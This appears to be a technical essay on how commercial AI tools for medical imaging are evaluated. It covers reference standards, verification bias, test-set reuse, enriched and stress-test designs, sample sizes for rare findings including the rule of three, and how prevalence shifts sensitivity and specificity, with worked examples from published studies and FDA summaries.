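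Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, measured the effect of changing the reference standard. They tested a Samsung tool for detecting lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, on 5,722 consecutive chest X-rays requested by general practitioners in Sheffield in 2020 and 2021. Ninety-two of the patients (1.6%) turned out to have cancer.

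| What counts as a positive case | Tool's sensitivity | Sensitivity of radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| The report mentions a suspicious nodule | 54.5% | Not applicable |
| The hospital's cancer team diagnosed cancer | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| The team diagnosed cancer, and a radiologist looking back could see it on the X-ray | 68.0% | 80.0% |

The software and the X-rays are the same in every row. The first row measures agreement with radiologists, the second the share of cancer patients whom the tool would catch, and the third how well it reads what is visible. The second is the most useful to a general practitioner deciding whether an unflagged X-ray is reassuring. A vendor that compared the tool's 68.0% with the radiologists' 66.3%, which comes from a different row, would misleadingly make the tool look slightly better, although it did worse than the radiologists on either definition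 of cancer.

CT is a stricter reference standard for X-ray tools because it shows far more than an X-ray does. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, paired 1,707 chest X-rays with CT scans taken at most two weeks apart. Radiologists could see only 55.4% of the CT-confirmed abnormalities on the X-ray, and only a quarter of the nodules. If a tool caught 80% of the visible nodules and none of the hidden ones, its sensitivity would be 80% in a study that counted only visible nodules, but 20% in one that counted every nodule on CT. The paper cites an earlier algorithm that scored 82.7% against what radiologists could see on X-ray and 69.6% against CT.

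When experts set the reference standard, an evaluator should find out how many there were, how they settled disagreements and what information they had. The Danish panel could consult each patient's earlier and later scans, which helps with doubtful cases. Experts who see the tool's answer before giving their own may lean towards it, and that raises both sensitivity and specificity. In the Turkish study by Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, the radiologists didn't look at the tools' output until they had finished labelling.

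### Whether anyone checked the unflagged patients

A biopsy or a detailed second reading is expensive, so researchers often reserve it for patients the tool flagged. This causes verification bias. Patients the tool missed never get the test that would reveal their disease, so the study counts them as healthy.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have a clot. The tool flags 80 of those 100, so its true sensitivity is 80%. It also flags 90 patients who have no clot.

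| Who gets the definitive test | Clots found in flagged patients | Clots found in unflagged patients | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| The 170 flagged patients and a random tenth of the other 830 | 80 | 2 | 98% |
| Only the 170 flagged patients | 80 | 0 | 100% |

The design in the middle row is sound if the researchers account for the patients they didn't test. They tested one in ten unflagged patients and found two clots, so they should expect about 20 among all the unflagged patients, which brings the sensitivity back to 80%. It would be wrong to add only the two clots to the 80, as though the researchers had tested every unflagged patient.

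Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, derive the size of the error for cancer screening. If every flagged patient gets the definitive test, their result comes to:

apparent sensitivity = sensitivity / (sensitivity + share of missed cases found later × miss rate)

In their example, the true sensitivity is 86% and only a tenth of the missed cancers come to light, so the apparent sensitivity is 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14), or about 98%. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so the error is the same for rare and common diseases.

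In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) ran Aidoc's tool for incidental lung clots on about 5,000 consecutive CT scans at a London hospital trust. It flagged 93, and radiologists confirmed a clot in 81. A review of a random sample of 106 unflagged scans found three missed clots. The paper reports a sensitivity of 96.4% (81 of 84) and assumes, for its full-cohort figures, that none of the unreviewed scans showed a clot.

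But three in 106 is 2.8%. If the same share of all 4,948 unflagged scans had a clot, the tool missed about 140, and its sensitivity was about 37%. That estimate is very rough, because it depends on three cases. The paper's confidence interval for the NPV corresponds to a sensitivity of about 17% to 65%. The upper end seems more likely, since 140 missed clots would mean a prevalence of 4.4%, and other studies cited in the paper found 1.3% to 2.6%. At 2.6%, sensitivity would be about 62%. But some of those studies also reviewed only a fraction of the unflagged scans, so their prevalences may be too low. Either way, the data don't support a sensitivity of 96.4%.

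Ambrogio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the misses and explain that the trust couldn't spare radiologists to read 5,000 scans again. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* (2025) reports that the tool found all 22 known clots, but it also cautions that incomplete checking of negatives may have inflated the tool's sensitivity.

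The Stockholm study has a milder form of the problem. The researchers reviewed every scan that a radiologist or a tool had called positive, but accepted the 3,517 scans that all five had called negative, so a bleed that all five missed would not be counted. Ten such bleeds would lower Aidoc's sensitivity from 90.3% to 85.5%. Two radiologists had read each scan, so the number missed is probably small.

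For cancer, researchers can wait and see who becomes ill, but they may have to wait a long time. Ringham and colleagues describe a screening trial with 335 cancers, 81 of which were missed by both screening tests and by the usual year of follow-up. These were found only because the investigators had planned a longer follow-up. A test that caught 200 of the cancers would have had an apparent sensitivity of 79% after one year and 60% after the longer period. Very long follow-up makes sensitivity look too low, because some of the cancers it finds weren't there when the patient had the scan.

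### Whether the tool had met the cases before

Software usually does better on the images it learned from than on new ones, so any overlap between training and test images makes the measured sensitivity and specificity too high. Test images from the same hospital as the training images can have a similar but weaker effect, because they share scanners, patients and labelling habits. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* (2025) criticises earlier research on fracture tools for using training and validation groups with similar demographics.

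In *The Challenge Dataset* (2022), Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tested a chest X-ray tool on the 250 most recent X-rays at an Ontario hospital group that had played no part in the tool's development. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. At the hospital group, sensitivity was 75.2% and specificity 82.9%. The 21-point drop in sensitivity is too large to blame on chance. Part of it may come from the reference standard, because the tool looked for ten types of abnormality, while a radiologist may call an X-ray abnormal for other reasons, such as a bone disease.

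Tests on images from other hospitals can still mislead if cancer is more common in those images than in practice. Samsung's nodule tool was trained on 17,210 X-rays from one South Korean hospital. Before the Sheffield study, researchers had tested it on 800 X-rays from four outside collections in South Korea, Germany and the United States, with sensitivities of 51.1% to 79.1%. The tool's sensitivity in Sheffield, 60.9%, fell within that range, so the earlier figures were a fair guide to it. But three-quarters of the 800 X-rays showed a cancerous nodule. With the Sheffield sensitivity and specificity, that mix would give a PPV of about 92%, whereas the PPV in Sheffield was 5.6%. If doctors there had ordered a CT for every X-ray the tool flagged, they would have done 999 scans. Following the radiologists' reports would have taken 171 scans and found more cancers.

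A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If developers look at the results, adjust the software and test it again on the same cases, the software gradually comes to fit those cases. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, discourages reuse and lists precautions for companies that reuse cases anyway. They should draw test cases at random from a growing pool, limit how often each case appears, show developers only summary results, and log every access. They should also report results separately for reused and new cases. If the tool does much better on the reused ones, it has probably adapted to them.

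### Which kinds of case were present

Most diseases have some forms that are easy to see and others that are hard to see, and a tool's overall sensitivity is an average weighted by how many cases of each the test included. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a Fujifilm tool on X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs, with CT as the reference standard. It caught 97.4% of the large pneumothoraces (more than 35 mm across at the widest point) but only 44.9% of the smaller ones, for an overall sensitivity of 61.0%.

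That overall figure fits a test set in which about 30% of the pneumothoraces are large. If 90% were large, the same tool would have a sensitivity of about 92%:

0.9 × 97.4% + 0.1 × 44.9% = 92.2%

A company that collected its cases from patients who had needed a chest drain would probably get a figure close to the higher one without falsifying anything.

The pattern recurs across radiology. In the Danish comparison, sensitivity was 33% to 61% for vague airspace disease and 9% to 94% for small pneumothoraces and effusions, but at least 81% for larger findings. For commercial brain-bleed tools, Alhasan and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 94.8% for bleeds within the brain tissue but about 84% for bleeds in the layers around the brain. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* (2025) tested three tools on children's X-rays. Sensitivity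 was 88.4% to 94.7% for the lower leg and forearm but fell to 72.8% for the elbow.

A tool's sensitivity can depend as much on how the image was made as on the disease. One of the two tools in the Turkish study caught 72.3% of pleural effusions on standard X-rays but 44.7% on those from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The other tool's sensitivity hardly changed. An intensive care unit choosing between them would learn very little from an average over both kinds of X-ray.

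An evaluator also needs to know whether the missed cases are the less dangerous ones. Missed pneumothoraces are often small ones, which doctors can usually just observe. But most of the visible cancers that the tool missed in Sheffield were masses larger than 30 mm, because its makers had trained it only on the smaller spots that count as nodules. A radiologist would be unlikely to overlook a mass that size, but a hospital that used the tool to decide which X-rays to read first could leave some of its most advanced cancers at the back of the queue.

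### When a manufacturer may choose the cases

Choosing cases is sometimes reasonable. At a prevalence of 1%, a company would need about 10,000 consecutive patients to get 100 with the disease, but it could get the same number from a set of 200 in which half are positive. The 2022 guidance therefore allows test sets enriched with positive cases. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it applies to software that marks possible abnormalities for a radiologist, not to triage or diagnosis tools, but the statistical reasoning holds for all three.

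The FDA describes three designs for testing how clinicians perform with such software:

- **A field test** follows the tool in actual clinical use. For a rare disease it may need too many patients to be practical.
- **An enriched study** uses old scans and contains more diseased patients than normal practice does.
- **A stress test** uses old scans and contains more difficult cases than normal practice does, all of them still within the tool's intended use.

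Enrichment with ordinary diseased cases doesn't by itself change the software's sensitivity, because the software scores each scan independently. It does distort the PPV and NPV, so the manufacturer has to recalculate both using a prevalence from outside the study. Radiologists who realise that half the scans in an enriched set are abnormal may look harder or call more findings suspicious than they would at work.

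A stress test normally underestimates a tool's standalone sensitivity, so comparing one company's stress test with another's ordinary test would be unfair to the first. In a reader study, however, a stress test can exaggerate how much the tool will help in daily practice if the tool helps most with difficult cases. The FDA still encourages stress tests because they show how a tool performs in important subgroups without a huge study.

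The guidance advises against choosing cases by how the device performs on them. A company testing a general tool for polyps (growths in the bowel) may add small polyps, because any evaluator can see that rule and allow for it. It shouldn't run the tool first and then add polyps that the tool found. The resulting set could look varied and difficult, but the sensitivity measured on it would be close to meaningless because the tool had already found the added polyps.

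Hospitals can build stress tests too. Sanayei and colleagues assembled 160 selected X-rays in addition to their 250 unselected ones. Sensitivity was 52.5% for 40 X-rays with critical findings and 50% for each of two groups of 20, one with unusual findings and one with a single finding. These figures are useful for locating weaknesses, but they don't predict the tool's everyday sensitivity, and the groups are too small for precise estimates. The tool and three comparison models all missed an obvious case of air leaking into the space around the heart, which can be a surgical emergency.

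### What independent tests show, and whether newer tools do better

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) pools 51 studies of software for detecting brain bleeds and reports an average sensitivity of 94.5%. The Stockholm results are a useful check on that average because the researchers ran all three tools on the same consecutive patients, 4.5% of whom had a bleed.

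| Reader | Bleeds caught, out of 176 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 108 | 61.4% | 97.2% |
| Tool B | 112 | 63.6% | 97.5% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| On-call radiologist, usually a trainee | 152 | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| Second, board-certified radiologist | 168 | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All three tools had FDA clearance and a CE mark, but two of them missed more than a third of the bleeds. Their sensitivities were below the lowest reported in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, 68.2%. Only about a fifth of the 32 studies in that review were prospective. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* (2026) rates the overall certainty of the evidence on these tools as low, mainly because of how studies selected patients and how much their results varied.

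Aidoc agreed to let Järlevi and colleagues name it, but the other two companies asked for anonymity. A hospital that uses another company's brain-bleed tool can't tell from the paper whether it has one of the two that did badly.

The Turkish comparison found similar gaps between products. One chest X-ray tool identified 78.1% of the patients with visible fractures and the other 23.3%. For nodules, the figures were 76.9% and 46.3%. Only the less sensitive tool had FDA clearance, and according to its manufacturer it was trained on about 4 million X-rays, compared with just over 300,000 for the other. It raised fewer false alarms for both findings, so some of the difference may come from where each company set its alert threshold.

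Fracture tools have some of the best recent results. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) covers 2,317 examinations from everyday emergency work, where radiologists could choose whether to consult the software. The software alone detected 93.5% of the fractures and flagged 95.6% of the patients who had one. This is at least as good as the 91% that the paper cites from an earlier pooled analysis, so in this case moving from research datasets to daily practice didn't reduce sensitivity.

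It's hard to say whether newer tools are better in general. The best results from 2025 and 2026 are very good, but the worst are no better than those from 2023, and the differences between products in the same year are larger than any visible trend. Publication dates also make the software seem newer than it is. The Stockholm scans date from 2022, and the Turkish X-rays from 2023 and 2024. Both studies tested convolutional networks, an older design than the foundation models behind some products the FDA cleared in 2026. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues say that current versions of the two tools may perform differently.

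The fairest comparison would run the old and new versions of one product on the same scans, with the same reference standard. Vendors could do this easily, since they have both versions. A hospital can at least ask which version produced a published figure. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, lists the versions in the Danish comparison, including Annalise Enterprise CXR 2.2 and Oxipit's ChestEye 2.6. If a vendor says a later release fixed the weakness with small findings, the hospital can ask for that release's results on small findings from consecutive patients.

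## Working out how many rare positive cases are needed

Even when researchers choose their cases fairly, chance can make a tool look better than it is. A tool that misses one bleed in ten has about a 12% chance of catching all 20 bleeds in a test. Including more positive cases makes this less likely, but they are hard to find when the condition is rare.

### Why the total number of scans matters little

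Patients without the disease don't enter the calculation of sensitivity. A test on 20,000 scans with 20 bleeds gives a much less precise estimate of sensitivity than a test on 400 scans with 200 bleeds. Adding patients without the disease only makes the estimate of specificity more precise.

A study's results sometimes show how few positives it had. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, 2.0% of the patients had a pneumothorax. The tool's sensitivity fell from 70% at the lowest threshold to 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% as the threshold rose. These equal steps of ten percentage points suggest that there were only ten pneumothoraces. Seven detections out of ten are consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 35% to 93%.

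That range is a 95% confidence interval. To calculate it, statisticians usually treat the positive cases like tosses of a weighted coin, each with the same chance of detection, so that the number of detections follows a binomial distribution. With the "exact" or Clopper–Pearson method, they rule out any true sensitivity that would produce a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5% of the time. The Wald formula is simpler:

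sensitivity ± 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of positive cases]

Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many positives. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* turns the formula round to give the size of study needed:

patients needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin² × prevalence)

*What is the significance of a new breast mass* applies this to women referred with a breast lump. For an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the study needed 73 cancers. About 20% of such women had cancer, so the study needed 365 women in total. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding 73 positive cases would require 14,600 patients.

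The Wald formula is too optimistic when sensitivity is close to 100%. If a tool catches 69 of 73 cancers, the exact interval runs from 86.6% to 98.5%, so its lower end is about 8 points below the estimate, compared with 5 under the Wald formula. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 24 imaging tasks and found that they differed in reliability, and that the number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. The exact method tends to give slightly too wide an interval, which is the safer error here.

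All these formulas assume independent cases, but X-rays of the same patient are not independent. In the Japanese pneumothorax study described earlier, the tool found 76 of 114 pneumothoraces, a sensitivity of 67%. Some patients contributed several pneumothoraces, and the sensitivity fell to 61.0% after Nakamura and colleagues adjusted for this.

### The rule of three

If the tool misses nothing in the test, the Wald formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the tool is perfect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against the same mistake when reporting a series of operations without a death. They recommended using about 3/n as the upper 95% limit on the probability of an event that hasn't occurred in n patients, provided n is above 30.

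The rule follows from the probability that a tool with miss rate m detects all n positive cases, which is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%.

- With 59 positives and a miss rate of 5%, the probability is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 positives without a miss support a miss rate below 5%.
- With 299 positives and a miss rate of 1%, it is 0.99²⁹⁹, also just under 5%. So 299 positives without a miss support a miss rate below 1%.

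At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding 299 positives takes about 60,000 consecutive scans on average. To have a 95% chance of finding that many, a hospital would need about 66,000. At 20,000 such scans a year, this would take more than three years, and the vendor may have replaced the software by then.

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) explains that the rule uses a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% at one end. A two-sided interval has 2.5% at each end, which makes the limit about 3.7/n. For example, an Aidoc triage tool that looks for 11 findings on body CT missed none of 146 cases of diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) at its most sensitive setting. The FDA (2026) summary gives a sensitivity interval of 97.5% to 100%, while the rule of three would put the lower end at 97.9%.

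### What one or two misses do

A single miss makes the limit more than half as large again. The table uses exact one-sided 95% limits.

| Misses | Rough limit on miss rate | Limit with 59 positives | Limit with 299 positives | Positives needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Positives needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Scans needed for the 1% limit at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
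| 0 | 3.0/n | 5.0% | 1.0% | 59 | 299 | about 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 7.8% | 1.6% | 93 | 473 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 10.3% | 2.1% | 124 | 628 | about 126,000 |

Planning for the smallest possible test is therefore risky. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none of 299 positives. Allowing up to two misses in 628 positives raises its chance of passing to 39%.

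A company should fix the number of positive cases, and how many misses it will allow, before the test starts. If it starts with 59 positives, sees one miss and adds another 34 in the hope of no more, it gives a bad tool another chance to pass, even though the table seems to permit this. If the company extends the test to 93 positives and then to 124 whenever it needs to, a tool that really misses 5% of cases passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

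### A cleared tool for pneumothorax

In March 2022 the FDA cleared a version of Aidoc's BriefCase that triages chest X-rays for pneumothorax. Aidoc's study used 139 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 480 without, from five sites, according to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase*. Sensitivity was 94.2% (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 97.8%).

That corresponds to 131 detections and eight misses among the 139 positive cases. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 10.1%, and the 480 negatives do not narrow that range. The result easily met the study's goal of 80% sensitivity. By the exact method, the lower limit for sensitivity would have stayed above 80% even with 18 misses. But to support a miss rate below 5%, the tool could have missed at most two of the 139.

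Other tests are of similar size. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a newer Aidoc tool, built from a foundation model, that detects pneumothorax and three other findings on CT. Its sensitivity for pneumothorax was 94.8% on 134 positives, with an interval of 89.5% to 97.9%. The software and the type of scan are different, but the uncertainty is almost the same because the number of positives is similar. Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence* reports 413 positives for a competing X-ray tool from Annalise, enough to make the interval about 40% narrower at the same sensitivity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023, most of them in radiology. Fewer than half had a reported sample size, and the median was 300. If half of those 300 cases were positive, even a tool that missed none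 of them could only be said to have a miss rate below 2%.

The BriefCase summary breaks the X-rays down by scanner manufacturer and the negatives by other diseases, but it doesn't break the pneumothoraces down by size. Suppose 40 of the 139 were small and all eight misses were among them. Sensitivity for small ones would then be 80%, with an interval of 64% to 91%. If only 20 were small, it would be 60%, with an interval of 36% to 81%. Overall sensitivity is 94.2% either way. Such a gap is realistic, since the Fujifilm tool that Nakamura and colleagues tested had an even larger one. Innolitics records that another triage tool, AIMI-Triage, is cleared only for moderate to large pneumothoraces, so a hospital at least knows not to rely on it for small ones.

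Even less is known about unusual cases. The one large pneumothorax that the Fujifilm tool missed was loculated (the air was trapped in a pocket). One miss in one case is consistent with any sensitivity from 0% to 97.5%. Suppose five of the 139 BriefCase patients had a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart, and the tool found all five. Its miss rate for that type could still be as high as 45%.

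Chest tubes can also hide a model's poor detection of untreated pneumothorax. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, an older model called CheXNet detected pneumothorax poorly in patients without a chest tube and notably better in patients with one. Doctors insert the tube to treat pneumothorax, so the model did best on the patients who least needed an alert. The Fujifilm tool didn't show this pattern, as tubes were about equally common among the cases it found and those it missed.

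### Ways to get more positive cases

The usual solution is enrichment, where a company takes 299 positives from hospital archives and adds a few hundred negatives instead of labelling 60,000 consecutive scans. The company must still find that many positives, and the archive search can bias the selection, as described earlier. Enrichment also changes how radiologists read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67% on a test set with 50% cancers, compared with 61% and 98% for the same mammograms in real screening.

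The PPV also needs reweighting for prevalence. In the BriefCase test, 131 of about 175 flags were correct, a PPV of 75%. The summary instead gives 53.3%, which is consistent with a prevalence of 10%.

Reweighting also lets a hospital choose which scans its experts label. Suppose a hospital has 60,000 head scans and its radiologists can re-read 8,000. They read all 3,000 scans that the tool flagged and find 280 bleeds. They then read the 3,000 that scored just under the threshold and find eight more. Finally, they read a random 2,000 of the remaining 54,000. Each scan in this random sample represents 27 scans, so one bleed among them would count as 27 missed bleeds and lower the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 89%. If the radiologists find none, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 81 missed bleeds among the 54,000, which would mean a sensitivity of 76%.

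*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes such sampling for checking online comments, and notes that poor sorting scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples likely errors more often within each group. This works best when the scores predict errors well, but *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that scores are often badly calibrated for rare categories.

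Sampling by subtype addresses the small-pneumothorax problem. The company collects a set number of large and small pneumothoraces and reports a sensitivity for each size. A hospital can then weight these sensitivities by its own mix of patients. This requires knowing that mix and having enough cases of each subtype. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a British breast-screening test with two datasets, one representative and one made up of positives. The second included 1,589 women, enough to examine sensitivity by cancer grade. Assembling it took ten years of mammograms from two screening centres.

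Pooling hospitals adds cases quickly but can hide a local failure. If ten hospitals each contribute 30 positives, and the tool misses six cases at one hospital and none elsewhere, its pooled sensitivity is 98%, but its sensitivity at that hospital is 80%. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports differences in performance between X-ray machines from several manufacturers. It also includes results recalculated without the machine on which performance dropped most, a sensible check on any pooled result.

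Bayesian methods combine the new test with earlier evidence, called a prior. If the prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, 100 positives without a miss give an upper limit of 2.9%, close to the rule of three. If the company adds 200 earlier cases, also without a miss, the limit falls to 1.0%, or to 1.5% if each earlier case counts as half a case. The difference depends entirely on how far the evaluator trusts the earlier cases, which may come from easier patients or an earlier version of the software. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* nevertheless favours using real prior information, partly because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers. This is reasonable if the company publishes the result with and without the prior.

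Developers can also insert simulated lesions into healthy scans. They can make as many as they like, so the confidence interval can become extremely narrow, but it applies only to simulated lesions. Synthetic cases are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a miss rate is low. For example, developers can move the same lesion around the lung to see where the tool misses it.

### Tools that look for many findings at once

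When a tool detects a dozen types of finding, its overall sensitivity mostly measures how well it detects the common ones. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positive findings, of which ten are of the rarest type. If the tool misses all ten and 20 of the others, its overall sensitivity is still 97%, with a narrow interval of about 96% to 98%.

RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Chest-CAD had a sensitivity of 90.8% (90.5% to 91.1%) on 20,000 chest X-rays. The tool marks several categories of abnormality. By the Wald formula, an interval that narrow requires at least 26,000 positives, more than the number of X-rays, so the calculation probably counted several findings per X-ray and pooled the categories. If so, a hospital can't use the figure to judge the tool's sensitivity for any one category.

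Aidoc advertises a mean sensitivity of 97% for its 11-finding CT tool and notes that performance may vary by finding. The trade news report *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, from AuntMinnie, repeats the mean. The FDA summary is more useful because it lists each finding separately. Sensitivity ranges from 94.0% for obstructive kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injury. The confidence interval for kidney stones is 88.9% to 97.2%, so the tool might miss as many as one in nine. Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans, about half of them positive, but needed only 1,769 different scans because the same scan can be used to test several findings.

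Without enrichment, the rarest finding determines the size of the study. Getting 59 positives takes about 1,200 consecutive scans at a prevalence of 5%, but 118,000 at 0.05%. A study sized for the average prevalence can therefore include too few positives for the rarest findings. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for many respiratory infections, assumed an average prevalence of 10% and collected 1,482 specimens. For an infection with a prevalence of 0.5%, that would yield about seven positives. The investigators expected this and planned to add stored and artificially prepared specimens for the rare infections.

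Testing each finding separately also raises the chance of at least one false pass. If a tool falls just short of the limit on 12 findings and each test has a 5% chance of passing it wrongly, that chance is about 46%. A company that sells the tool for whichever findings pass will therefore sometimes sell it for one that passed by luck. The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software calls for a statistical adjustment, fixed in advance, when a manufacturer makes several performance claims. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 findings, showing a miss rate below 5% then takes 107 positives without a miss for each finding instead of 59, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes 546 instead of 299.

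The adjustment is unnecessary if the company will sell the tool only when all 12 findings pass, because a tool that isn't good enough on one of them is unlikely to pass every test. But a good tool may fail too, since a tool with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 28% chance of passing all 12. Aidoc's CT tool avoided both problems for sensitivity because its goal was only 80%, and the lowest of its 11 lower limits was 88.9%. With a goal of 95%, only spleen injury and diverticulitis would have passed.

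## Allowing for changes in sensitivity when prevalence changes

A test with several hundred positive cases can measure a tool's sensitivity precisely, but only for patients like those in the test. Hospitals often buy tools that the manufacturer tested in populations where the disease was much more common than among their own patients. The usual advice is to keep the published sensitivity and specificity and recalculate PPV and NPV using the local prevalence. This can be good enough, but the published sensitivity is sometimes wrong for local patients by 20 percentage points or more.

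### The textbook rule and its condition

Monaghan and colleagues give the textbook rule, that sensitivity and specificity are "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes". In their prostate cancer example, the test should find the same share of cancers whether 10, 499 or 1,000 of 2,162 men have the disease, because sensitivity is calculated only from men with cancer. They add that study design and patient mix can affect this stability in practice, but they don't discuss this further.

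The rule is common in work on AI too. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image classification tasks, treats sensitivity and specificity as inherent properties of an algorithm. In its example, an algorithm keeps a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% when it moves to patients with a different prevalence. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score that combines results from patients with and without the disease, falls from 0.70 to 0.56.

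The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that only the numbers of ill and healthy patients change. The ill patients must have the same mix of obvious and subtle disease, and the healthy ones must be as easy to mistake for ill as before. The images, alert threshold and reference standard must also stay the same. Deleting half the bleeds at random from a collection of head scans would meet these conditions, and sensitivity would change only by chance. But when a hospital sees few bleeds, it is usually because it scans different people for different reasons.

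### How far accuracy varies between studies

Researchers have checked the rule against large collections of published studies. Most of these studies concern blood tests, physical examinations and conventional imaging, so they are only an indirect guide to AI tools.

One such analysis covers 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, each pooling studies of a single test. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. The link with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23. Specificity was lower at higher prevalence in all eight, and sensitivity was higher in two of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra point of prevalence, with the smaller effect in tests whose specificity was near 95%. For a test like that, a 20-point rise in prevalence would lower specificity by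 about 2 points, which many hospitals could ignore.

Some changes are much larger than the average, including one in radiology. For CT scans for pulmonary embolism, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence went from 25% to 82%. In a hospital where 30% of the scanned patients have a clot, the PPV would be 89% using the accuracy estimated for that prevalence, but 73% using the accuracy estimated for a prevalence of 57%.

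A later and much larger analysis, of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, found that prevalence was linked to both sensitivity and specificity. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence group, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the low-prevalence group would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the high-prevalence group.

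The pattern is less regular when researchers compare health-care settings instead of prevalences. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, compared 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist. Median prevalence was 19% before referral and 32% after, so the pattern above would predict lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral. None of the 13 tests showed this. Before referral, seven were more sensitive and less specific, two were better on both measures and four were worse on both. Sensitivity before referral ranged from 30 percentage points higher than after referral to 22 points lower, and the test that was 22 points lower was the only imaging test, ultrasound for inflamed sinuses. Some of this variation is probably noise, because several comparisons rest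 on a handful of studies per setting and many confidence intervals overlap.

None of these studies shows that prevalence causes the change. *Why sensitivity and specificity were 'associated with' prevalence*, a letter replying to the larger analysis, objects that the data come from different tests for different conditions. It also notes that places with little disease need tests with very high specificity. If doctors there choose stricter tests or thresholds, specificity will be higher and sensitivity lower, which is the pattern the analysis found. This objection is partly answered by the analysis's method, which ranked studies within each meta-analysis and so mostly compared the same test for the same condition. But doctors in different places can still use different thresholds for the same test.

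A difference in prevalence is still a useful warning. The analysis of 23 meta-analyses also tested whether features the studies had recorded, such as the setting and how patients were referred, explained the changes in specificity. In six of the seven meta-analyses where this was possible, prevalence predicted the changes better than any of these features. So when a hospital's prevalence is far from a study's, its patients probably differ from the study's patients in ways that the paper doesn't mention.

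### Milder disease and referral

Researchers call one such difference the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains it with a simulation. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and counts as ill if that value is above a cutoff. The test measures the value with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies are close to the cutoff. When the whole population's values fall, fewer people are ill, and those who are ill tend to be only just above the cutoff. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each by around 30 percentage points across the simulated range of prevalences.

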